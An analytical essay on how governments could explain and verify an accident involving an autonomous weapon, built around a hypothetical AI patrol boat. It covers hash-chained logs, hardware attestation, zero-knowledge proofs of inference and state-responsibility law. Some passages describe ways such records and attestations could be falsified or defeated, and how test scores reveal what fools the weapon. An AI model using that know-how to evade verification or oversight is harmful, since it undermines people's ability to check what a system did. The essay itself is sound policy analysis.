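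On 4 December, 25 days after the alarm, a fairly junior State Department official gave the American reply to a counselor at the Soviet embassy. According to the National Security Archive, the reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered that this was not satisfactory, and that they had raised a "profound and natural concern" rather than started a polemic. Odom may have been right that Brezhnev also wanted to score a point, but a calm technical answer would have served Washington either way, and Brown's account had been at the White House since 21 November at the latest.

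Brown had assured Carter that new rules for the test computer eliminated the chance of another such incident. On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, but for a different reason. Routine messages that should have reported "000" launches had 2s in place of some zeros, so they reported first 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the computers produced almost the same information three days later. Engineers blamed a 46-cent chip. A Senate report attributed the second alarm to NORAD's attempt to reproduce the first, but in July Brown told Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

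When Dobrynin asked about these alarms, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie assured him that human judgment would prevent any danger of war. That answer was reasonable in 1980 because duty officers had caught every error, but a state couldn't give it if its boat had fired without human approval.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, during what it called routine maintenance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements. Pakistani radar detected the missile at 18:43 local time, and it crossed the border three minutes later. It crashed near Mian Channu at 18:50, after travelling 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It damaged some property but hurt no one. The missile apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, so India could not stop it after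 launch.

India could still have called Pakistan. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that India did not use the direct line between the two armies' commanders. Indian officers were busy shutting down their missile systems to prevent another launch. This was a sensible precaution, but it could not reassure Pakistan unless Pakistan knew about it. According to the same sources, Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India and held back only because a first assessment suggested that something was wrong. Pakistan grounded aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly kept frontline air bases on alert until 14 March.

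India had facts that Pakistan needed and could have given them in a few sentences. Pakistan's officers placed the launch near Sirsa, where their radar had first detected the missile. Indian officials later said it came from near Ambala, almost 175 kilometres away, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks they were probably right. The Pakistani military also said the missile had been heading for an Indian firing range before it turned, which Indian sources denied. Pakistan called the missile "certainly unarmed", whereas Bloomberg's sources said it had failed to arm itself because it never reached its intended destination, a difference that would matter to a government trying to guess at intentions.

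Pakistan went public on 10 March. India made its first statement the next day, two days after the launch. It blamed a "technical malfunction", called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced a court of inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). No rule fit the case exactly. Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022) mentions a 2005 agreement under which each country gives at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and its launch was unplanned. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, points instead to a 1991 agreement that requires both countries to report and investigate accidental airspace violations promptly.

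On 12 March Pakistan's foreign office rejected India's "simplistic explanation" and published its own questions. Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch* lists them in full. Pakistan asked for the missile's type and route, why it had been ready to launch during maintenance, what safeguards existed against accidents, and why India had not told Pakistan at once. It also asked whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile. These questions cover all four that the patrol boat's owner would face. Pakistan also demanded a joint investigation because the missile had landed on its territory. Its national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, asked whether the launch was "something more intentional" and said it was hard to believe anything the Indian government said.

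India never answered the demand for a joint investigation, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper. It soon changed its own explanation from a technical malfunction to human error. Both explanations can be true, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that India had just sold the BrahMos to the Philippines for about $375 million, and human error is less damaging to exports than a faulty missile. On 23 August the Indian Air Force announced that it had dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures, as Kadidal (2022) reported.

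The technical cause became public only because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court. In March 2023, government lawyers opposing the case conceded that the missile could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. A year later, the air force told the court that the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box, Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024) reports. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reports that the air force also said the crew knew this and failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing. Sharma disputes the findings.

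India took two years to say publicly that some connectors had remained attached, even though the launcher had no neural network and the court of inquiry needed to hear only sixteen witnesses. A government that takes this long to explain a simple mechanical problem will probably not explain an AI system's classification score quickly.

The dismissals did not convince everyone in Pakistan. After more details emerged, the Pakistani analyst Atia Ali Kazmi still ruled out an accident and thought India had most likely fired on purpose. China was not satisfied either when the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others in April 2000 over the Belgrade bombing. In both cases, the country at fault chose whom to punish after an investigation that the other side took no part in.

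Luck and timing did more than the hotline to keep the peace in 2022. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* credits a recent ceasefire that was holding, Pakistan's decision not to attribute intent to India, and both armies' preoccupation with other borders. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) judges that the same accident could have been catastrophic during the two countries' 2019 crisis. The patrol boat's owner would have to explain its incident during a crisis like that one.

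### Calls that Beijing did not answer

China and the United States set up a hotline in 1998. Karson and Koh write that China did not answer American calls on it in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. They add that China left the Defense Telephone Link dormant in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China did not formally suspend the link in either case, but it cancelled several related military dialogues over Pelosi's visit, which Karson and Koh think made the link unusable.

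The United States complains that Beijing treats these lines as favors and withdraws them just when they are needed. Karson and Koh also mention Washington's worry that China will ask for concessions in return for joining a new channel, as it has before. They favor a separate line for AI incidents, which US officials said in September 2026 they were planning (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*). Karson and Koh would house it in civilian agencies because military contacts are usually the first to be disrupted.

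China objects that hotlines deal with crises too late. In a 2023 paper for a meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, it insisted on "the precedence of crisis prevention over crisis control". It also condemned the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks. On this view, a country worried about collisions near China's coast should send fewer planes there. A dependable hotline could even make matters worse if it encouraged American commanders to take risks because they believed a phone call would fix any accident. This is a serious argument, though it also suits the Chinese government, which wants those patrols to stop.

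It doesn't fully account for the silence, because Beijing has plenty of hotlines. Miller lists Chinese lines to Russia, South Korea, India, Vietnam, Taiwan and Japan, and China and Russia notify each other of missile launches. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest a more bureaucratic reason when they describe a Chinese government unused to routine communication without constant oversight from above. If that is right, an unanswered phone may mean the officer beside it has no instructions and doesn't dare improvise. China's leaders also had a political reason not to pick up in 1999, because taking the call would have meant listening to an American apology before they had decided whether to accept one. After President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026, Xi Jinping called for making good use of diplomatic and military channels, which may signal a change.

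The patrol boat's owner should therefore not rely on a single hotline. Like China in 1999, its rival would be facing deaths and a furious public, and might see even answering the call as a concession.

### Reaching someone, and being believed

Hotlines have the best record at getting a message through, provided someone at the other end is willing to take it. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its forces' alert level and wanted Moscow to know that this was not aimed at Russia. The military's link in the Pentagon was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a few sentences through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket after notifying the Russian foreign ministry. The notice never reached the defense ministry or the crews watching the radar, and President Boris Yeltsin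 and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the equipment for ordering a nuclear strike. After the patrol boat's attack, a message that stopped at the foreign ministry would be of as little use to the captain of the next cutter.

The centers have also proved good at passing technical facts, as long as both sides agreed beforehand on what to send and in what format. They carried more than 25,000 notifications under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Nothing comparable happened in the accidents. The Americans gave their NATO allies the cause of the 1979 alarm before they replied to Moscow, and the Indians gave theirs to a court in Delhi. Capacity wasn't the obstacle, and it would not be for the patrol boat, whose shorter log would fit in an email. But someone has to decide that the rival may have it, and without a prior agreement that decision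 can take weeks. (The public record may be too gloomy. Drennon noted that presidents had kept nearly all hotline messages secret, so successes could be missing from it.)

A secure line does little to make a message believable. It assures the recipient that the message comes from the other government, which is useful when anyone can forge a statement or a video, but it doesn't show that the message is true. Kosygin accepted that Johnson had sent the information about Syria, but he compared it with his allies' reports and concluded that it was wrong. Moscow had no trouble believing Armitage's message because the reason for the alert was on television.

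The patrol boat's owner has nothing so obvious to point to, so it might do best to announce the recall in its first message, since the rival can watch the recall for itself. A short message such as "All our boats of this type turned for port at 05:50" does not require an engineer.

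## Could rivals check the evidence without seeing each other's secrets?

The rival can watch the recall on its own radar, but the log of the attack is stored on the owner's computers. The rival's engineers will wonder whether somebody changed the log after the attack. The owner's admirals will be reluctant to hand it over because it also shows how the boat picks its targets. Cryptography can ease both worries, but mostly if the owner was already using it before the incident.

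### Fingerprints of the log

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long in the common version called SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string. Changing even one digit of a time stamp produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string. In a hash commitment, the file's owner publishes the string early, keeps the file, and can later show that the file hasn't changed.

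Suppose the patrol boat closes a section of its log every minute and computes

fingerprint(n) = H(fingerprint(n − 1), log(n), random number(n))

where H is the hash function and n counts the minutes. The boat sends each fingerprint to a third party, such as a standards office in a neutral country, which notes when it arrived. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so they form a chain. If the navy later deleted an order from the log for 05:10, the fingerprints for that minute and every later one would no longer match the office's copies. All this takes 32 bytes a minute, or about 46 kilobytes a day.

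After the attack, the owner hands over the log and the random numbers for 05:28 to 05:36 and keeps the records from the rest of the patrol secret. The rival's engineers start from the office's fingerprint for 05:27, apply H to each minute in turn and compare the results.

The random numbers prevent guessing. The entry for an uneventful minute might contain only the boat's position, to the nearest 100 metres, in a patrol area 50 kilometres square. That leaves 250,000 possible entries, and a laptop could hash them all and find the match in about a second. Mixing in a long random number that the navy keeps secret makes this search infeasible.

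The boat's link to shore was down from 05:29:50 to 05:36:05, so the office would have received nothing during the most important minutes. The chain partly fixes this, because the boat's latest fingerprint, sent when the link returns, covers all the missing minutes. The staff on shore learn of the shooting only then, so if that fingerprint reaches the office by 05:37, they have had about a minute to invent a different story.

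The log could still have been false from the start. The chain would be intact even if the camera's clock was wrong, a program on board had written scores that the network never computed, or a commander had sent the real order over another radio. A dishonest navy could also keep two logs, lodge a chain for each and open the more convenient one, so the office should accept only one chain per boat. The owner can also refuse to open the record for a particular minute, but the rival will at least know that a sealed record exists and that the owner is withholding it.

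The cutter's side should do the same. In the Il-20 case, Russia published a competing account three days after the Israeli delegation showed its evidence in Moscow. If both navies submit fingerprints of their radar recordings before either reveals any data, neither can adjust its data to fit or contradict the other's.

Armed forces already use hash functions to check software and messages. In 1995, a company called Surety began printing fingerprints of its customers' records in the New York Times, where nobody could quietly change them afterwards. But no navy has said publicly that it gives fingerprints of its weapons' logs to an outsider.

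### Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed sealing weapon records in this way. It was written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots, to support a treaty that would ban weapons from choosing and attacking targets without a human decision. Inspectors could hardly confirm that an armed drone had no autonomous mode, because adding one might take only new software. Gubrud and Altmann therefore suggested checking afterwards that a person had controlled each attack.

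The operator's console would record what the operator saw, a video of their hands on the controls, and their commands. The operator and the responsible commander would each have to guard a physical key, which would supply a code identifying its holder. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", so called because everyone would know its hardware and software, would store only a hash of the record and the time of the command. Inspectors from a treaty organization would periodically collect the hashes and times and keep them in a database.

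A second glass box on the weapon would detect each shot and note the time. The console would send its hash to this box right after the command. If the console's time stamp came before the shot, and the weapon's box held the matching hash, the shot could have come from that console. After a suspicious attack, the organization could ask the state to open only the record for that attack.

In the case of the patrol boat, the box on board would show 22 rounds fired and no hash from any console. That would be about the best support available for the claim that nobody ordered the shots, although a secret order through an unregistered console would leave the same trace. The record would also prove that the owner had broken the treaty, so a government might have to admit a violation to show that the shooting was an accident. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some automatic defenses, such as those that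 shoot down missiles heading for a crewed ship, but an uncrewed boat returning fire would not qualify.

The proposal is also too slow for a crisis, because the hashes stay in boxes on the owner's bases and vessels until inspectors visit. Supporting an accident claim would require boxes that transmit the hashes immediately. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true for records that contain video, but it would not be true for a short text log without added random numbers.

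Gubrud and Altmann restated the plan in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014), a note for diplomats who were saying that no state would ever allow inspection of its software. They admitted that their paper was not widely recognized, and the plan remains a proposal.

### Signed reports from the boat's own chip

A sealed log might record that the boat was running model version 4.2 when it was running something else. Hardware attestation is meant to catch this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a procedure in which a processor sets aside a protected area that even the computer's operating system can't tamper with. The processor hashes software piece by piece as it loads into this area, then signs the final hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature and compare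 the hash with that of the approved software, without seeing the software itself.

For the patrol boat, the navy would lodge the hash of version 4.2 and its settings before the patrol. A signed report from the boat, sealed in the log at start-up, would indicate that the boat had loaded that version with its threshold of 0.90.

Companies mostly use attestation to check on rented computers in someone else's building, where they worry about a dishonest technician. The navy that owns the patrol boat has laboratories and plenty of time to tamper with the chip in private. After researchers showed that a device attached to a computer's memory could defeat the protection on several Intel processors, Intel (2025) repeated that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind. That is a reasonable position for a chipmaker, but a suspicious admiral would reject the evidence because of it.

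The rival also has to trust the manufacturer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation only moves trust to the chip vendor's keys, firmware and resistance to snooping. Between the United States and China, one side would have to accept a signature from a company that the other side's government could pressure. Commercial products, including Nvidia's H100 AI chip, already offer attestation. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which assesses tools for checking treaty compliance, concludes that attestation on AI chips still needs research before it could be used for that purpose.

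### Proving what the network computed

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The navy might want to prove that the network with a certain fingerprint produces an attack score of 0.93 from the camera frames sealed at 05:32:40. The rival could confirm this without learning anything about the network's weights.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Neural networks spend most of their effort multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables, A and B, with 1,000 rows and columns each, takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer C, pick a column r of 1,000 random numbers and see whether

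A × (B × r) = C × r

which takes only three million. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. In the arithmetic used by Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, where numbers wrap round at about two billion, the chance of missing the error is at most about one in two billion. Practical systems link many checks of this general kind through every layer of the network. They derive the random numbers from a hash of the prover's own committed values, so that nobody has to be present to ask questions, and the zero-knowledge ones also mask the values that the checker sees.

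The time needed to prove which model wrote a reply has fallen quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. It was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each word. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds, but by default it checks only one token. Solberg's system, Sable, covers every token of a long reply, though for a smaller model. The older system in the table, zkLLM, produces proofs that can protect a model's parameters (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Its figures come from tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

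| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |

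A proof still takes much more computing than the answer. Solberg puts it at 41 to 50 times as much for Sable, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives about 72 to 94 times for FlashProve, plus 39 minutes to prepare each model. This much computing, money and time is trivial for a navy that wants to prove one decision. The patrol boat's image network is also far smaller than any of these models, so a proof within minutes seems realistic, though someone would first have to build the software.

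Another difficulty is that most of these systems prove the output of a slightly different model from the one that ran. They need whole numbers, while ordinary AI chips use rounded decimals, so engineers make a whole-number copy of the model. Sable's copy chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's differs from its original at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. Song points out that an honest operator may be unable to produce a proof because the copy gives a different answer. In a crisis, that failure would look like guilt. A navy could avoid it by running the whole-number version on the boat. This would also help with replay, because whole-number sums come out the same in any order.

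Some researchers reduce the work by checking only a random sample of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI* reports that its method seals the entire computation in 5.8 milliseconds and opens selected parts in a fraction of that time. But those parts include some of the model's actual weights, which a navy wants to hide. Sampling is also poorly suited to checking the computation behind a single gunshot. If a cheat alters one piece out of 1,000 and the checker opens 100 at random, the cheat escapes detection nine times in ten. Song's own system uses samples and, at its default settings, would accept a reply even if nearly half the computation behind it was wrong. That suits its purpose of catching companies that secretly serve a cheaper model.

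The proof also doesn't show where the image came from. Song defines the claim as possession of a valid computation, whichever machine performed it. A navy that had ordered the attack could stage some flashes, run its network on the recording afterwards and produce a valid proof of the score. The proof becomes useful when the navy has already lodged fingerprints of the camera frames, the score and the network's weights. Together, the proof and fingerprints show that the network gives 0.93 for a recording that already existed at 05:37. The rival still can't be sure that the recording is genuine, but the cutter's surviving crew know what they did at 05:32.

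A better use might be testing. The rival's engineers could submit their own scenes, and the navy could return each score with a proof that it came from the same sealed network. This would answer the complaint that the owner picks the tests and might swap the software. But the scores would reveal what fools the boat, so the two sides would have to agree on a small number of scenes.

All of this depends on the rival trusting the proof software. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's security, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. During a blockade, a foreign ministry can't check whether they do. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference might help verify limits on the pace of AI development, which is the closest these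 systems come to arms control. They are prototypes for chatbots, and no armed force has announced using one.

### Laboratories and witnesses

Where mathematical methods can't settle the question, someone both sides trust could examine the secret material and report only the result. The French accident bureau did this with the tapes from Korean Air Lines 007 and the recorders from PS752. The chemical weapons treaty organization in The Hague has a standing system in which it sends samples to designated laboratories in different countries and mixes in controls, so that the chemists can't tell which result matters. Russia still disputed the findings after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. Its foreign minister pointed to another chemical that a Swiss laboratory had found, which the organization said came from a control sample.

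No laboratory has a comparable role for military AI. Such a laboratory would need cleared staff, hardware that matches the weapon's, and practice on invented incidents. The weapon's owner would also have to let its targeting software leave the country or let the examiners in.

From 2007 Britain and Norway developed an "information barrier" for nuclear inspections, a device that measures a sealed container and shows only a green or red light to indicate whether it holds what its owner declared. Because they designed it together, neither had to trust a machine the other had built in secret. A joint examination team for the patrol boat could work in the same way. The owner would load the network into a computer that both sides had inspected, and the computer would check the network's fingerprint against the lodged one. The rival would then feed in the recording, and the screen would show only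 whether the gun would fire.

The British and Norwegian device was a prototype for exercises, and no equivalent for AI exists, even as a prototype. Fujimoto and Benz write that verifying weapons across borders would take a computing system that every participant trusts with sensitive measurements, which they call an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge. They want governments to agree on which parts of a military AI system others may inspect, such as its weights, code, training data and logs. Even in the BrahMos case, where far less was at stake technically, India never answered Pakistan's request for a joint investigation.

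Inviting witnesses is simpler, and Russia tried it in 2015. On 24 November that year, Turkey shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. Turkey said the plane had spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace and ignored repeated warnings, while Russia insisted the plane had never crossed the border, according to the Associated Press's *Black box from Russian jet downed by Turkey damaged* (2015). The flight recorder might have shown who was right. On 18 December, the Russian defense ministry opened it in front of reporters and diplomats, according to DW's *Russian fighter jet* (2015). The ministry had invited experts from 14 countries. Most refused, The Moscow Times (2015) reported, but Chinese and Indian experts attended, and American and British experts were expected to observe the decoding.

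Everyone in the room could see that the microchips were broken. Three days later the air force announced that it could not read the data because 13 of the 16 chips were destroyed and the others damaged, The Irish Times reported. In TASS's *Most microchips of downed Russian bomber's data recorder are damaged* (2015), an official held out some hope for one chip. The witnesses could vouch for the damage, but not for the plane's course. Lodging a hash of the data would not have helped, since nobody can rebuild a file from its hash, but sending a second copy of the data to base during the flight might have helped.

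### A minimum file for AI incidents

Rivals could agree in advance on a short form that either would send after an incident. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists incident sharing among the measures that a workshop of AI companies, academics and officials thought useful. It doesn't specify what a military form should contain, but civilian schemes offer a start. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. Its criteria cover when an incident happened, what harm it did and to whom, which system caused it and how much autonomy the system had. Recorders in automated cars also log the operating mode and the software version. Neither scheme covers military orders, so the form would need a new section for them.

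The table drafts such a form and fills it in for the patrol boat.

| Field | Civilian model | The patrol boat's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and harm | OECD framework | 05:32:43 UTC, on the blockade line; four dead |
| What the AI did, and in which mode | OECD framework, car recorders | Classed three flashes as an attack and fired 22 rounds, in automatic return-fire mode |
| Orders and communications | None | Standing order to return fire only if attacked; link down from 05:29:50 to 05:36:05 |
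| Software | OECD framework, car recorders | Model 4.2, threshold 0.90, fingerprint of the weights |
| Other systems with the same software | Aviation warnings about faulty parts | Forty boats, recalled at 05:50 |
| Sealed evidence | None | Fingerprints of the log and video; a list of what the owner is withholding, with reasons |
| Next update | Air accident reports under Annex 13 | Results of the replay within 72 hours; name of a contact officer |

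An officer could complete this form within an hour or two, because they don't have to explain why the network gave 0.93. The field for withheld evidence may be the most useful. After PS752, the Canadians could only guess what the Tor unit's records contained. With a list of sealed items, a rival would know what evidence exists and could ask for it specifically.

A rival can also use the form against its sender. If the first entry lists four dead and the true number is five, or if the threshold turns out to have been 0.85 instead of the reported value, the rival has a signed error to cite. Each field should therefore allow "not yet known", because an honest duty officer will often have to give that answer.

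### Would a navy deposit even a fingerprint?

Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to enter security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities. A skeptic would go further and say that no military will deposit any information about its weapons under an arrangement that needs a rival's approval. The history of biological arms control supports this view. Fujimoto and Benz note that decades of negotiation have produced no formal system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, and they expect military AI to be harder to verify because software is intangible and changes so fast.

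Gubrud and Altmann reply that a hash reveals nothing until the state opens the record. This is true of the contents if random numbers are mixed in, but it overlooks the pattern of deposits. Fingerprints arriving from individual boats would show how many were at sea and when one lost its link. Headquarters can hide this pattern by combining the fleet's fingerprints every minute, using random filler for boats that are in port or silent. It hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single string remains, and sends only that string to the office. To open one boat's minute later, the navy reveals the fingerprints needed to link it to that string, which number six for a fleet of forty.

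The reply is weaker against a different worry, the loss of deniability. A navy with no sealed log can say that its records are incomplete or secret, and its rival can't prove otherwise. Once the fingerprints exist, everyone knows that there is a file for 05:32, and refusing to open it looks like an admission. Naval lawyers will see this, and they may also suspect that a rival would provoke incidents just to demand the logs. I expect the loss of deniability to put off more governments than fear of espionage. Cryptography can't remove the problem, because the fingerprints are informative only if they limit what a navy can deny.

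A navy can lodge a fingerprint with a neutral office without anyone's approval, tell no one else, and decide after an incident whether to mention it. Glass boxes, shared computers and joint laboratories all require a treaty or at least a deal, and there will be no time to negotiate one during a blockade. Even an owner that has prepared nothing can hash the log as soon as the boat reports and include the 32-byte fingerprint in the message announcing the recall.

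## What does a government risk by explaining?

After the government that owns the patrol boat has sent out a fingerprint of the log, it still has to decide how much of the log to disclose. Its lawyers may worry that an honest account would give the rival a legal claim. Its admirals will expect such an account to show the rival how to defeat their boats, and its ministers may have to contradict something they said that morning.

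### The state answers for its boats

Legal analysis usually starts with the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts, and lawyers widely treat its articles as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy here because the acts of armed forces are the state's own, even when an officer disobeys orders. If a local commander had switched the boat to automatic fire against instructions, the state that owns it would still be responsible. Zigane (2026) concludes in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that using AI changes neither condition.

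Unless the rule in question requires intent, a state's legal responsibility depends only on its act. A government that proves nobody ordered the shots may therefore calm the rival's leaders without helping its own legal case, because it has also confirmed that its boat fired.

The owner might plead that the machine malfunctioned. The articles excuse a state in cases of force majeure, when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. A storm that blows a military aircraft across a border can qualify, but an accident caused by neglect does not. In 1906 a bullet from a French warship killed an officer on the USS Chattanooga as the American ship entered the Chinese harbour of Chefoo. The French were at rifle practice and kept firing when the Chattanooga came into the line of fire. The United States agreed that the death was an accident,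 but argued that it could not have happened if the French had taken proper precautions, and obtained reparation.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, distinguishes a mechanical malfunction, which lawyers usually treat as force majeure, from an overlooked design flaw, which can make the state responsible. A jammed rudder might therefore excuse the boat's owner, but a misclassification probably wouldn't, because nothing broke and the navy had chosen the threshold. The International Law Commission allows the plea in some cases where a state contributed to the event unwittingly and in good faith, but even a successful plea would not settle whether the owner must pay compensation.

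### What the owner would owe

A state responsible for a wrongful act must make full reparation, which means restoring, as far as possible, the situation that would have existed without the act. For a death, tribunals have generally added up what the victim would have contributed to the family, the value of the care the victim would have given, and reasonable compensation for grief.

Compensation can be small. Iraq paid $27 million for the 37 sailors its aircraft killed on the USS Stark in 1987, or about $730,000 each. At that rate, the four deaths on the cutter would cost about $3 million, which a navy could easily afford even after adjusting for inflation.

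The other obligations may be harder to accept. For injuries that money can't repair, a state owes "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement of the breach, a formal apology, or an inquiry into the causes. The US Navy held such an inquiry after one of its submarines hit the Japanese fishing vessel Ehime Maru in 2001. The articles rule out satisfaction that humiliates the responsible state.

If circumstances require, the state must also offer assurances, usually verbal, that the act won't happen again, or guarantees, which involve preventive measures. After Russian warships mistook British trawlers for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them at the Dogger Bank in 1904, Britain demanded "security against the recurrence of such intolerable incidents". The state that owns the patrol boat could guarantee that a person will approve every shot, but that would keep restricting how its navy fights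 long after the blockade ends.

Governments often avoid the legal question by paying ex gratia, meaning without admitting that they owe anything. The United States paid the victims of the Belgrade embassy bombing this way, and the 1996 settlement over Flight 655 also contained no admission of fault. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million, about half of its claim, after a satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canadian territory. Some lawyers infer from such payments that states do not regard honest mistakes as violations. Pacholska finds this inference weak because states compensate the victims of obvious violations in the same way.

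In a crisis, that ambiguity lets the owner offer money within days while both governments keep their legal positions. The families get money but no acknowledgement, and the rival's newspapers may well call it hush money.

### When the excuse becomes the evidence

A detailed explanation can rebut one accusation but support another. Press reports that outdated data had led to the Minab strike suggested that nobody had meant to hit a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the same finding as evidence of a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military had not taken all feasible precautions.

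Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) concludes that an error caused by an outdated database falls well short of the intent required for the relevant war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. But it adds that failing to check the database can itself violate the duty to take precautions, and could also support a charge of negligent dereliction of duty under American military law. The officers involved might reasonably prefer that nobody publish a precise account of who checked what.

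Critics can also combine a government's past explanations into a case against it. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) drew on the US military's own assessments of civilian casualties to argue that its errors were far more common than it acknowledged, and that it had done too little to learn from them. They think some of these "mistakes" may be crimes. A military that had kept no such assessments would have been harder to criticize, which gives militaries a perverse incentive not to keep them.

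Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks the law. The principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and some lawyers think an attack that hits civilians by mistake violates it whatever the attacker believed. Others argue that directing an attack at civilians implies intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. Pacholska finds modest support for requiring intent, including a 2005 decision in which the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission looked for evidence that Eritrea had meant to shell civilians. Just Security takes the stricter view, though it notes that the United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith.

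Pacholska applies this to an invented military base. Villagers carrying machetes flee towards it at night, and its automatic defenses flag them as attackers. In one version, the commander asks sentries to check, they confirm the threat, and the commander approves the shot. Pacholska thinks there may be no violation, and that it makes no legal difference whether the bad information came from software or from the sentries. In the second version, the system fires by itself, and she holds the state responsible because the commander deployed it without doing everything feasible to verify the target. The patrol boat case is closer to the second version.

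She leaves open whether wrong intelligence from an AI system is a mistake of fact or a technical error. Lawyers have traditionally not treated technical errors as violations, and she warns against classing every AI malfunction as one. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) goes further and objects to focusing only on whether the software made an error. It argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence at Minab, but turned it into operations at unprecedented speed and left fewer chances to check it. The same objection would apply to a navy that blamed a single bad score.

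The two states in the blockade are not yet at war, so the owner's lawyers would probably worry most about the UN Charter's ban on using force. The law is unsettled on whether a state may be excused if it wrongly believed it was under attack. Lawyers who accept the excuse generally require the mistake to be reasonable. To show that, the owner would need its training data and test results, but those files might also reveal that engineers had already seen the boat react badly to flashes at dawn.

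### What an enemy could learn

The patrol boat's log shows that its sensors detected the cutter at 2,100 metres in poor light, and that its gun fired 3.1 seconds after the flashes. Both figures would be useful to an enemy captain. The log also shows that the boat lost its link to shore for more than six minutes, which would help the rival's jamming crews judge how well their equipment works.

Releasing the test results is more dangerous. The navy might publish the scores from its reruns to show how unusual the accident was. An enemy could conclude from them that the boat might not shoot back if attacked at noon or from further away. A rival that wanted a second scandal could instead recreate the conditions of the accident by sending a cutter towards another boat at dawn and flashing a lamp.

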